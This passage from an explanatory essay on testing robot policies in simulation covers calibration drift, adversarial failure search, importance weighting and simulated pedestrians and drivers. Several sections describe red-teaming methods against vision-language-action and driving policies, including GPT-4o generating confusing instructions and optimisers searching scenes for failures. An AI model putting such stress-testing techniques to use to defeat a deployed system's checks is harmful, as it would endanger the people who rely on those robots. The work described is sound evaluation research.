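A policy without cameras can't detect the error until the peg touches the wrong place. Retraining such a policy with 5-millimetre errors didn't help with pegs, where simulated success was 32% before and 30% after. Adding a component that estimated the error from recent readings gave no consistent improvement either, because readings from before contact contain almost no information about the error. Cameras supply that information, but the policy also needs training examples that show how to use it. With cameras, simulated success was still only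 32% when the examples came from a teacher that couldn't see the error, but between 89% and 96% when the examples corrected for it.

A policy can also fail when the errors in its training data cancel out. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team added fixed joint-angle errors to recorded demonstrations and tested the resulting policies on a real two-armed robot that handled test tubes. When the errors averaged zero but every recording contained one, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials. When a quarter of the recordings were correct and the rest had errors in a consistent direction, it succeeded in 67%, about the same as with entirely correct data. With 30 trials per group, the gap is too large to be chance. The policy apparently needs some examples that match the robot it will control.

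### How robots change with use

A small angular error causes a position error that grows with distance. If a camera turns by 1 degree, an object 80 centimetres away appears to shift by about 14 millimetres. If a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, turns by half a degree, an object 50 metres away appears to shift by about 44 centimetres, which could place a cyclist in the wrong lane. Similarly, an encoder offset of 0.3 degrees at a robot's shoulder moves a hand 80 centimetres away by about 4 millimetres. Errors of this size are realistic even for a new arm. *Screw Attention* (2026) reports that the factory model of the Franka, a widely used arm, gets the hand's position wrong by 3.3 to 8.8 millimetres on average. In simulation, joint offsets of a similar size lowered the performance of the paper's policy by less than 2 percentage points, but larger ones caused a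 sharp drop.

Errors in inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, grow with time. A constant acceleration error β produces a position error of ½βt² after t seconds if nothing corrects it. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Many simulators omit this drift, according to Aljalbout and colleagues.

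Heat changes how motors, sensors and batteries perform, so a robot may behave differently after an hour of work. Dirt on a lens covers the same part of every image until someone wipes it off, unlike simulated pixel noise, which changes from frame to frame and rarely hides anything for long.

Gripper wear is difficult to represent with one number. Cui and colleagues shrank the rubber pads on a simulated gripper by up to 25% to represent wear, which did almost no harm. Pads 25% too large were worse, and in one task the gripper dropped a mug on the way to a microwave. But real rubber may also become smoother or harder, and changing a pad's size doesn't reproduce that, so the result is weak evidence that worn pads are safe.

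### Measured losses

Several recent experiments, including those by Chang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues, have measured how much less often robots succeed when their hardware no longer matches their training. *Shadow* (2025) tested a real arm whose policy uses the camera's calibration to mark out the robot in each image. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) tested simulated robots with cameras in new positions, comparing π0.5, a successor to π0, with a policy designed to handle camera changes.

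| Experiment | Fault | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, policy without cameras | 5 mm error in estimated position | Real arm | 89% to 34% |
| Chang and colleagues, policy with cameras | 5 mm error in estimated position | Real arm | 92% to 83% |
| *Shadow*, mug task | Camera calibration error of 1 cm and 5° | Real arm | 98% to 64% |
| *Shadow*, mug task | Camera calibration error of 2 cm and 10° | Real arm | 98% to 20% |
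| Cui and colleagues, eight policies | Eleven kinds of hardware fault, middle severity | Simulation | 93% to 77% |
| Cui and colleagues, eight policies | Eleven kinds of hardware fault, highest severity | Simulation | 93% to 51% |
| *VersaCamVLA*, π0.5 | New camera positions | Simulation | Down 16 points |
| *VersaCamVLA*, policy designed for changing cameras | New camera positions | Simulation | Down 0.8 points |

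In the experiment with test tubes, a joint-angle offset on the real robot made all 30 trials fail. Training on many camera views doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a real robot trained this way hung headphones on a stand in only 5 of 30 trials with a new camera position, compared with 14 using the paper's own method.

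Some calibration errors have little effect. *G3VLA* (2026) reports that performance fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points when its policies were given calibration that was wrong by up to 1 centimetre and 1 degree. The rotation errors in *Shadow* were at least five times larger, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

Nearly all of these losses come from errors that the researchers introduced on purpose. Cui and colleagues state that their severity levels don't represent measured drift. Chang and colleagues come closer to measured error, since their 2.5-millimetre level matches the error that remained after they calibrated their own camera and arm. At that level, the policy without cameras succeeded in 69% of real trials. The experiments therefore give a reasonable idea of how much error a policy tolerates, but not of how soon an ordinary robot would develop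 that much error.

### Failures that the ranges exaggerate

Randomised tests also produce spurious failures, partly because extreme values turn up too often. Suppose a simulator varies 20 properties independently and uniformly. The chance that at least one falls in the most extreme tenth of its range is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

Almost every simulated robot then has something badly wrong with it, while most real robots leave the factory with nearly all their properties close to normal. If developers know how often each condition occurs in real robots, they can reweight the results to match.

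Drawing each property independently can also combine values that don't occur together, such as a freezing motor and a hot battery, and it makes some real combinations too rare. If heat pushes four properties into the worst tenth of their values together on one day in ten, independent draws produce that combination on average once in 10,000 runs.

Training on overly wide ranges can make a policy worse under normal conditions. When Chang and colleagues retrained their camera-free peg policy on 5-millimetre errors, its success rate in simulation with a perfectly known position fell from 99% to 84%. One of Shehata's early versions also did worse because its ranges were too wide.

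### A camera that moves 0.1 millimetres a day

Suppose the dish robot's developers know that its camera may be slightly out of place. At the start of each simulated episode, they draw an offset uniformly between -5 and 5 millimetres. The policy succeeds whenever the offset is 4 millimetres or less in either direction, so its success rate in the test is 80%.

In the kitchen, the camera starts in the right place, but its bracket slips by 0.1 millimetres a day, always in the same direction. The robot succeeds every time until about day 40 and fails every time after that. The 80% success rate happens to be correct as an average over the first 50 days, but it isn't the robot's success rate on any single day. The developers would probably expect one failure in every five attempts, while the family would get a robot that works for 40 days and then stops working. After day 50, the offset is outside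 the tested range.

Real trials wouldn't necessarily catch this. If the developers tested the robot during its first month, every trial would succeed, however many they ran.

The same simulator would reveal the 4-millimetre limit if they recorded success separately for each offset. If they also measured how fast the bracket slips, they would know to realign the camera about once a month. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that a loose camera mount calls for repair and recalibration, and warns that retraining after every deviation could teach a policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine.

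## Which failures does adversarial search in simulation exaggerate?

Randomly chosen test conditions rarely include the worst ones for a robot. Adversarial search finds those faster by using the results of earlier runs to choose the next condition. But some of the failures it finds happen only in the simulator, and others are so rare in reality that a raw count of failures makes the robot look far more dangerous than it is.

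### How a search chooses its next test

The developers first decide which parameters may vary and by how much. For the dish robot, these might be the mug's position, the camera's angle and the brightness of the kitchen light. The developers also need a score that shows how close each run came to failure, such as how near the mug came to hitting the rack. If the robot passes its first hundred tests, they can use these scores to decide where to look next, which they couldn't do with a list of passes. An optimiser, a program that looks for the inputs with the highest score, then takes the conditions that came closest to failure, changes them slightly and runs the test again.

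In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping software fails. Their program represents each road as a list of angles and lengths, and scores each run by how far the car strays from the centre of its lane, counting anything above 2.2 metres as a failure. It starts with 20 random roads, then repeatedly combines the highest-scoring ones by swapping their ends and changes some of the angles and lengths. This applies to tests the same kind of artificial selection that produced the Khepera controllers in the 1990s.

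Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, searched over 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of the table and its reflections. Their optimiser draws eight scenes at a time from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the scenes with the highest scores. Some scenes don't match the instruction, for example when the robot is told to pick up the bowl next to the plate but the bowl is at the other end of the table. The program then moves the objects just enough to make the scene match. Without this repair, the search could collect failures at tasks that no robot could do.

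Each scene gets only four runs, and with so few, luck can make a scene look dangerous. Suppose a policy fails in 20% of runs in every scene. The chance of exactly three failures in four runs is

$$4 \times 0.2^3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026,$$

so among 1,000 scenes, about 26 would show a failure rate of 75%, and a search would pick out those 26. This is simulation optimisation bias in reverse: choosing the best policy exaggerates success, and choosing the worst scene exaggerates failure. Running the chosen scenes again in the same simulator would correct this error. Zhao and colleagues' search also has a bias in the other direction. It gives no credit to scenes in which all four runs fail, because it needs some successful runs to retrain the policy.

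### Deformed objects on real robots

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* describes a program that deforms objects to find shapes that a robot often fails to handle in simulation. A person, or an AI model that reads both images and text, picks a few points on an object's surface for the program to move, while other points stay fixed. The program bends the surface smoothly between these points, so a screwdriver still looks like a screwdriver. It tests each new shape from many starting positions, keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and moves some of their points again.

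The search lowered simulated grasping success by 76% compared with the original objects. It lowered success at opening drawers by 99% when a person chose the points. When the distance the points could move was limited, success still fell by 58% for grasping and 45% for drawers. Moving the same points randomly lowered grasping success by 65%, so the optimiser contributed less than these figures suggest.

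The researchers then 3D-printed four of the shapes. They ran 40 real trials with each plug and 20 with each of the other two objects.

| Object | Success with original shape (real) | Success with deformed shape (simulated) | Success with deformed shape (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first shape | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Plug, second shape | 90% | 45% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | Not given | 30% |
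| Screwdriver | 90% | Not given | 35% |

All four shapes also caused serious problems in the real world. The ten-point difference for the second plug is small enough to be due to chance. Retraining the policy in simulation on each plug shape raised real-world success rates to 90% and 82.5%, which suggests that the simulated and real failures had the same cause.

This is good evidence that a search can find real failures. But shape is probably one of the easier properties to reproduce outside simulation, because a 3D printer can copy it closely, while making a mug with a chosen friction is much harder. Four shapes are also a small sample. The researchers didn't test the drawers on hardware, although these produced the most extreme failures in simulation, and they caution that results may not carry over to every task and object.

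### Instructions that confuse a robot

A search can also keep the scene fixed and vary the instruction. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a picture of the robot's surroundings and a short description of the task, and asked for challenging ways to phrase it. They ran the robot on each instruction in simulation, put the instructions it failed on into the prompt as examples, and asked for more. In each round, they generated five sets of instructions and kept the most varied set.

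A policy called 3D-Diffuser succeeded 90% of the time with the original instructions of CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, and 53% with the new ones. On a second benchmark, RLBench, its success fell from 79% to 3%, even though the researchers used only the first round of new instructions. They suspect that the policy had learned too narrow a style of instruction, because RLBench builds its training instructions from templates. A second policy, GR-1, also failed on many of the new CALVIN instructions, so the failures were not all due to a quirk of 3D-Diffuser.

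Errors in contact physics probably matter less for these failures, since a sentence is the same in simulation and in a real kitchen. But a failure can also come from a badly worded sentence. In one CALVIN task, the robot has to grasp a red block and turn it to the right. One generated version of the instruction was "Rotate the position of the red block toward the right", which a person might reasonably take as a request to move the block sideways. If the robot did that, the benchmark would record a failure.

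### Pedestrians who walk into stopped cars

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) proposed searching for the most likely path to a failure, since some failures in traffic are unavoidable and very unlikely ones matter less. The method treats the surroundings as an agent trained by reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it from aircraft collision avoidance to cars, and noted that it still needed more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians.

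Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used the method on cars approaching a crosswalk. At each time step, the search chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how much noise to add to the car's sensors. It then receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run reaches a failure} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,D & \text{if time runs out first} \\ -M & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

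where D is the distance between the car and the pedestrian, and M measures how unusual the search's latest choice was. The total is highest when fairly ordinary choices lead to a failure.

In a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures the search found were of the same kind. The first car stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then moved to within half a metre of it, which no driving software could have prevented. When Corso and colleagues also rewarded the search for finding failures unlike its earlier ones, it found 4 cases in which the car braked too little and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. In the other 15, a pedestrian still approached a car.

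In a separate test with one car and one pedestrian, the researchers counted a collision only if the car had broken formal driving rules. This produced more useful failures, including one in which sensor noise prevented the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

Even a failure of this kind may exaggerate the danger. The penalty M applies to each step separately, so a search can push every sensor reading in the same direction without incurring an extra penalty. If real errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, 20 in a row will all fall in a given direction about once in a million attempts. But if the sensor has a lasting offset, the errors will fall in the same direction every time. Developers should therefore find out how the real sensor behaves before they dismiss the failure.

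### Why searches collect simulator faults

An optimiser searching for failures can't distinguish a weak policy from a faulty simulator, because both produce high scores. Simulator faults often produce the highest scores because they can leave the policy no way to respond, as when RoboTwin's physics engine threw a can out of its basket. A policy with a real weakness usually still succeeds some of the time.

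Suppose the dish robot's simulator can run 10,000 conditions. In 100 of them, the policy has a real weakness and fails 40% of the time. In another 10, a simulator fault makes the mug collide with an invisible edge, and the policy always fails. It succeeds in all the others. If the developers choose 1,000 conditions at random and run each once, they can expect about four real failures and one spurious one. If they instead use an optimiser to find the ten conditions with the highest failure rates, all ten failures will be spurious.

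A search can also find only failures caused by the parameters it varies, and developers tend to include the ones that are easy to change. Zhao and colleagues' 25 numbers cover positions, lighting and colour, but not friction, motor delay or wear. Most simulators represent a lamp's position with three numbers but have no setting for a worn rubber fingertip. The bias is probably even stronger for red teams that edit camera images or generate video. After such a search, developers might have a hundred failures caused by lighting and none caused by worn grippers, and wrongly conclude that lighting is the robot's main weakness.

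### Attacks that worked better on simulated images

In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella measured how well simulated failures match real ones for a one-sixteenth-scale self-driving car. They built a simulated copy (a "digital twin") of the car, its camera and its 11-metre track. They trained three designs of lane-keeping network, each once on simulated images and once on real ones. All six networks drove 50 laps in normal conditions without leaving the track.

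The adversarial attack was a faint pattern that the researchers computed for each network and added to its camera images to push the steering left or right. They tested 36 set-ups, each for one lap in simulation and one in reality. The simulated car failed in 32 of them and the real car in 22. No attack had a worse effect in reality than in simulation, so every real failure had also appeared in simulation. The miss rate was therefore zero, and precision, the share of simulated failures that also occurred in reality, was 69%. Eight of the ten spurious failures came from one network design, Chauffeur, which failed in eight of its 12 set-ups in simulation and in none in reality.

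The researchers attribute the difference to simulated images being cleaner than real ones. A pattern tuned to predictable pixels loses some of its effect when real noise and changing light alter them. This explanation seems plausible, but the simulated and real cars used separately trained networks and separately computed patterns, so training may explain some of the difference. The attack was also applied digitally in both settings. A pattern printed on a sign would have to work from many distances and angles, and simulation might exaggerate its effect even more.

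Ordinary image problems, by contrast, more often led to worse outcomes in reality than in simulation. Stocco and colleagues also tried 285 set-ups with blur, noise, simulated weather and similar corruptions. Reality was worse in 76 and simulation in 44. Changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation showed the pattern most clearly, causing failures in 27 of 45 set-ups in simulation and 38 of 45 in reality. The real car also failed in 25 of 86 analysed set-ups that the simulated car had passed.

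The researchers conclude that developers can test adversarial attacks in simulation alone. On this evidence, developers who did so would miss few real failures, but nearly a third of their repairs might address problems that the real car doesn't have. They couldn't rely on simulation in the same way for blur or bad lighting. The networks' own uncertainty helped to identify the missed failures, since the half of the 86 set-ups with the highest uncertainty in simulation contained 21 of the 25 missed failures.

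### Accepting a failure only if several simulators show it

A failure that comes from a fault in one simulator should disappear in another. Sorokin and colleagues used this idea to filter out spurious failures of three lane-keeping systems. On one 70-metre road with three curves, a car stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

Their method, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators. It favours roads that differ from those already tried and on which the car strays far from its lane in both simulators, with similar results. The researchers then ran a sample of the failures five times each in any simulator that the search hadn't used, and called a failure valid only if it recurred every time. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% of those found by searching in a single simulator. The results varied widely. With BeamNG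 and Donkey as the two simulators, 99% of the failures were valid for one driving system and about 25% for another.

The comparison somewhat favors the pairs, because a failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two further simulators, while a failure from a pair had to recur in only one. If 70% of failures recurred in each further simulator, about 49% would recur in both, which is close to the reported 47%. The improvement could therefore come mostly from discarding failures earlier rather than from a better search. For one driving system, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair.

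A more serious objection is that the simulators may share an error. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators reveals a true defect, but they didn't test a real car. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, and all three simulators show the same sunny asphalt road. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that most simulators also assume that motors respond instantly.

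Suppose two simulators each produce false failures in 10% of conditions. If their errors are unrelated, both will produce a false failure in only 1% of conditions. But if half of each simulator's false failures come from a shared simplification, both will produce one in at least 5% of conditions. Adding ten more simulators with the same simplification wouldn't bring that below 5%.

Requiring agreement can also hide real failures. BeamNG is the only one of the three that models how a car's body bends and deforms. If a failure on a real road depended on that, only BeamNG would show it, and developers who require agreement would discard it. They might therefore raise both precision and the miss rate. A safer approach is to keep a separate list of failures that appear in only one simulator and test them in real trials when time allows.

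### Weighting failures by how often they happen

Even when every failure is real, an adversarial search gives a misleading failure rate, because it tests dangerous conditions far more often than they occur. Suppose developers run 10,000 simulated tests of a self-driving car. Half use a situation that makes up 0.01% of real driving, such as a child running out from behind a van, and the car fails 30% of them, or 1,500. The other half represent the rest of driving, and the car fails 0.1% of them, or 5. The raw failure rate is about 15%. Importance weighting corrects for testing the dangerous situation so often.

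To correct this, the developers multiply each result by the ratio between how often its condition occurs in real driving, p(x), and how often it occurs in the tests, q(x):

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, y_i,$$

where n is the number of tests and y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A failure with the running child has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. A failure in other driving has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or almost 2. The 1,500 failures therefore count as 0.3 and the 5 as 10, so the weighted failure rate is 10.3 in 10,000, or about 0.10%. The raw rate was almost 150 times too high.

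The weighted rate is less certain than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from five failures. By chance there could easily have been two or nine, which would have made the rate about 0.04% or 0.18%. The 5,000 tests with the running child contribute very little to the overall rate, but they are still useful because they measure the car's behaviour in a situation where failure could be fatal.

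Weighting is also harder when an optimiser selects the tests. Its selections depend on earlier results, so the developers may not know q(x), and weighting cannot correct for conditions that were never tested. Developers can avoid this problem by fixing the mix of tests in advance, as in the example. They also need real driving records to estimate p(x).

Importance weighting corrects for how often each situation appears in the simulation, but not for errors in the simulated physics. Suppose the simulated brakes respond instantly while the real ones take a fraction of a second, and this delay raises the failure rate in ordinary driving from 0.1% to 0.3%. The weights would stay the same, so the developers would still calculate 0.1%. They would have to measure the brakes or test the car on a real track to discover the error.

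## What do simulated people leave out?

People and robots react to each other, so a simulated test needs a way to decide how people respond. Developers mostly do this by replaying recorded movements, writing rules, training software to imitate recordings, letting volunteers steer avatars, or asking a language model to play a role. Each method leaves out different behaviour and so misses different failures.

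### Recorded movements

*nuPlan*, a driving benchmark presented in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), can replay every car, cyclist and pedestrian exactly as a real car's sensors recorded them. This works well while the tested car drives like the one that made the recording. Suppose the original car crossed a junction one second before a pedestrian stepped off the kerb. If the tested car cautiously slows down and arrives one second later, the replayed pedestrian walks into its side. The simulator records this as a failure, although a real pedestrian would have waited.

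Replay also hides some failures. A replayed pedestrian can't respond when the car hesitates, so the test will never show the two of them stopping, starting again at the same moment and colliding. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) at the robotaxi company Waymo add that replayed road users seem far more aggressive than real ones, because they keep to their recorded path whatever the car does.

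### Scripted rules

Scripted road users do react, but only to what their rules mention. Many driving tests use the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration as

$$\dot{v} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right].$$

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its driver's desired speed, a the maximum acceleration and s the gap to the car in front. The desired gap, s*, grows with the car's speed and with how fast the gap is closing. The formula includes nothing else on the road. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that these cars can't react to a vehicle in the next lane, and that such passive traffic can hide a tested car's weaknesses. If the tested car cuts in aggressively, the scripted driver behind it never speeds up to close the gap and is never distracted by a phone. *nuPlan* applies these rules only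 to vehicles and replays the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

Rule-based traffic can also make good driving score badly. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replayed a human driver's recorded route through simulated traffic and scored it out of 100. The human scored 75.86 among rule-based cars and 94.25 among cars that had learned from recordings. *CaRL* (2025) reports 80.3 for human driving in rule-based traffic and 93.5 in replayed traffic. The scores are probably lower in rule-based traffic because the simulated cars don't move as the real ones did when the human drove past them.

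The choice of traffic also affects comparisons between driving systems. In *nuPlan-R*, changing from rule-based to learned traffic raised the score of Diffusion-Planner, a learned system, from 83.21 to 88.46 and lowered a rule-based system's score from 72.42 to 70.75. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that such shifts come partly from the scoring, because some measures reward a car for staying close to the human recording. Neither kind of traffic is real, so these scores can't establish which comparison is right.

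Mobile robots meet scripted pedestrians too. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) moves its crowd with the Social Force Model, in which each person heads for a goal and is pushed away from obstacles and other people. The paper describes the result as a close match for real crowds. *Ratatouille* (2025), by contrast, says that simulated people move differently from real ones. It tested 11 versions of a navigation policy in 27 simulated scenarios with "regular" and "aggressive" pedestrians, but because of this difference, its researchers also ran the robot among real people, including in a public food court at lunchtime.

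Simple scripts can still be useful. In *Beyond Isolation* (2026), human operators steering a robot usually waited when a simulated pedestrian paused, but learned policies tended either to give up on the person or to drive on into their space. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) reports that a policy trained among simulated crowds worked on a real robot in a school corridor without further training. That is favourable evidence, although a corridor run can't show how the robot handles a pupil who deliberately jumps in front of it.

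### Learned agents and their realism scores

Learned agents imitate recorded behaviour and can respond when the tested car does something new. The Waymo challenge measures how realistic they are. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and simulate the next 8 seconds, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They submit 32 possible futures for each scene. The organisers then take nine quantities, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions, and calculate how probable the 32 futures make the values in the recording. The overall score is

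$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j\, m_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j = 1,$$

where N is the number of scenes and mᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the result for quantity j in scene i. Collisions and leaving the road have twice the weight of the other quantities.

In 2023 the winning entry scored 0.645. Agents that kept their speed and direction scored 0.287, and a copy of the true recording scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum. The winner was therefore close to the maximum on average, but further below it on collisions and distances between road users.

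A high average score is very weak evidence about rare behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian panics in one scene out of 10,000. Agents that never panic would lose at most 0.0001 points, while the gap between the two best entries was 0.009. Recordings of ordinary traffic also contain few people who play chicken with a robotaxi, refuse to cross because they don't trust it, or block it as a joke. Agents trained on those recordings will rarely do these things, so a car that responds badly to them will pass.

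Some entrants made their agents even better behaved by discarding simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues object that distracted drivers exist, and that discarding collisions afterwards can remove ones that the tested car caused. The 2023 rules also allowed no new road users to appear during a simulation, so no child could run out from behind a van. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines another common measure, the scene collision rate, as covering collisions among simulated road users but excluding the tested car.

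### Volunteers in virtual reality

Real people can also enter the simulation. *Habitat 3.0* (2023) lets them steer a virtual body with a mouse and keyboard or a VR headset while a simulated robot works beside them. Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) used headsets in *Assistive VR Gym* to check whether simulated patients were a good substitute for real people. They had trained two robots, the PR2 and the wheelchair-mounted Jaco arm, to feed a person, give them a drink, scratch an itch and wash their arm, using simulated patients who had fixed heights and held still. Eight volunteers then took the patients' place for 16 trials each.

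| Policies | Patients | Average success, PR2 | Average success, Jaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Simulated | 46% | 46% |
| Original | Volunteers in virtual reality | 50% | 16% |
| Revised | Volunteers in virtual reality | 55% | 37% |

With volunteers, the Jaco sometimes moved behind the wheelchair instead of scratching the itch, and the PR2 moved away from a person it was supposed to wash. The researchers traced these failures mainly to body height and bending at the waist, neither of which had varied in training. After they varied both and retrained the robots, the revised policies did better with volunteers but scored about the same as the original ones with simulated patients. Further simulated tests would therefore not have shown that the revised policies were better.

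The volunteers' percentages are rough because each is based on 32 trials. All eight volunteers were able-bodied, aged 19 to 24 and trying to help the robot succeed. Erickson and colleagues say that uncooperative movement needs further study. A headset also can't reproduce the push of a real arm. Volunteers are good at producing confusion, hesitation and odd postures, but less good at producing fear, since people who know that nothing can hurt them may not flinch.

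### Language models playing a role

A language model can play hundreds of different people cheaply. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PopNavShift*, gave Gemini 3.7 Flash 600 written character descriptions and asked how each person would respond in eight encounters with a robot. Fixed formulas turned the answers into seven numbers for each simulated pedestrian, such as walking speed, reaction delay and willingness to give way. The researchers then compared three ways of steering a robot in 7,488 runs. They also measured the delay that the robot caused each pedestrian j,

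$$\Delta T_j = T_j^{\text{robot}} - T_j^{\text{no robot}},$$

by repeating every scene without it.

Tan and colleagues put 202 of the characters under a deadline and changed nothing else about them. This reversed the ranking of two steering methods in 8.6% of comparisons based on the robot's travel time, and in 22.4% of those based on the average delay to pedestrians. A team that tested only with unhurried characters could pick the wrong steering method for a robot in a railway station. The study shows that rankings depend on the assumed crowd, but it doesn't show how a real crowd would behave, because Tan and colleagues did not fit their formulas to the movements of real pedestrians.

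The formulas also limit what the language model can express. It may describe a terrified person, but the simulated pedestrian can't move faster than 1.8 metres per second, which is a brisk walk. The model must choose among continuing, slowing, stopping, yielding, passing and making a detour, so no simulated pedestrian can kick the robot or ride on it.

*PACT* (2026) tests a household robot with ten simulated people whose plans depend on personality profiles. Real participants matched the simulated behaviour to personality descriptions more often than chance would predict. The researchers also compared the simulated plans with those of real people over several days. These checks are decent evidence about ordinary routines, but weaker evidence about how people behave after a robot breaks something they value.

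### A model of a surprised driver

Drivers facing a sudden danger are hard to imitate because recordings contain so few of them. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Schumann, Engström and other researchers from TU Delft and Waymo tested a learned traffic model called ADAPT on a scene in which an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane, and the model matched human behaviour poorly. They instead built a simulated driver from what psychologists know about perception and decisions.

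This driver judges another car's motion from how large the car looks and how quickly it seems to grow, and can't detect very slow growth. It predicts many possible paths for the other car, favouring those that obey the rules of the road until the other car breaks them. It then checks how well its own plan would turn out. A plan that will probably end in a crash produces a surprise signal S, which builds up over time. In outline,

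$$E_{t+1} = E_t + \lambda S_t,$$

where λ sets how fast the total E grows. The driver makes a new plan only when E reaches a threshold. In one run, the car in front braked. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 to reach the threshold and 0.2 to move its foot between pedals, so it started to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

The researchers compared the model with people in driving simulators. For the swerving car, they tested 21 or 22 people at each of three angles. At the middle angle, where there was no clear escape on either side, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When it could consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. They then tested 26 people in each of two versions of a junction scene that they had not used to tune the model. The model's typical response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Without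 the gradual build-up of surprise, the model avoided every crash in the harder version, where some people crashed. In a test of a self-driving car, a simulated driver who reacts instantly would prevent crashes that the car's mistakes would cause on real roads.

The model still simulates a very attentive driver. About a tenth of the people in the harder junction scene crashed without any visible reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model doesn't represent distraction. It also assumes that other vehicles don't respond to it, and it can't yet represent how a driver notices a pedestrian stepping in from the side. Waymo (2026) calls the model Reference Driver (ReD) and uses it as a standard for how well a careful, competent human would avoid a crash. A driver who never looks away suits that purpose, but a simulated street full of such drivers would be safer than a real one.

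### Gestures, right of way and orders

Much human behaviour around robots depends on convention, which simulators often replace with a label. *SocRATES* (2024) gives the robot a simulated pedestrian's gesture as a number. The test can show whether the robot obeys a signal to stop, but not whether it can tell that signal from a wave to a friend. A script also times the pedestrian's arrival so that the two meet as planned, which removes the awkward timing of many real encounters.

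Right-of-way rules vary between countries. Schumann and colleagues note that the rules on turning right at a red light differ between North America and Europe, and that they have tested their simulated driver only against Anglo-American habits. A car could pass tests with drivers who expect it to yield, then surprise drivers elsewhere who don't.

In a home, the robot also has to know whose orders to follow. Sheetz and colleagues warn that existing robots often rely on the human operator to judge whether a command is safe. One of their planning exercises has a robot cleaning a house with curious children and pets. If a test treats every simulated speaker as the owner, the dish robot can't fail by handing a knife to a child who asked for it. Similarly, a robot can't fail on privacy by filming a simulated guest who has no way to object. Sheetz and colleagues want people and software to look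 for such gaps together, because they think software alone shouldn't make ethical judgements. In their exercises, ChatGPT proposed every change to the list of situations and actions, and one of the researchers narrowed its suggestions, so the list could still miss anything neither of them came up with.

### If real people can't take part

Developers can reply that some tests are too dangerous for real people, so an imperfect simulated child may be the only one available. Waymo compares its reference driver to the crash dummies that carmakers have long used. The comparison is partly fair, but a dummy only has to react to a collision as a human body would, while a simulated pedestrian also has to decide when to step off the kerb.

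The reply is strongest for the collision itself. Researchers can safely use real people to study most of what leads up to one, as they did in the driving-simulator studies and the virtual-reality trials, and developers can use those results to correct their simulated people. Montali and colleagues also suggest searching real driving records for more close calls and collisions, which would add examples of frightened and careless people to the data without putting anyone else at risk.

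## What does agreement between simulated and real success rates prove?

Developers often check a simulator by testing several policies both in simulation and on a real robot. If the policies that do well in simulation also do well on the robot, the simulator can help developers choose between policies. But a simulator can rank every policy correctly and still miss at least half of their failures.

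### Paired trials

To run paired trials of the dish robot, developers might list 20 arrangements of mugs and plates, run the policy from each one in simulation, then set out the real dishes in the same places and run it again. Zhang and colleagues, who studied a plush toy and a rope, overlaid each simulated starting scene on the live camera picture so that a person could move the real objects until they lined up with the simulated ones. *SimFoundry*, which builds simulated scenes from video, places each object in 25 positions over the same area of the table in both simulation and reality, but the exact positions may differ.

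When simulated and real runs are closely matched, developers can count each failure that the simulation missed or that occurred only in simulation. Most studies instead calculate a success rate for each policy and compare the simulated rates with the real ones. This makes exact matching less important, but the rates don't show which runs failed.

### Pearson correlation and MMRV

Suppose the developers test N policies, and policy i has a success rate of Rᵢ in reality and Sᵢ in simulation. With a bar for the average over all the policies, the Pearson correlation is

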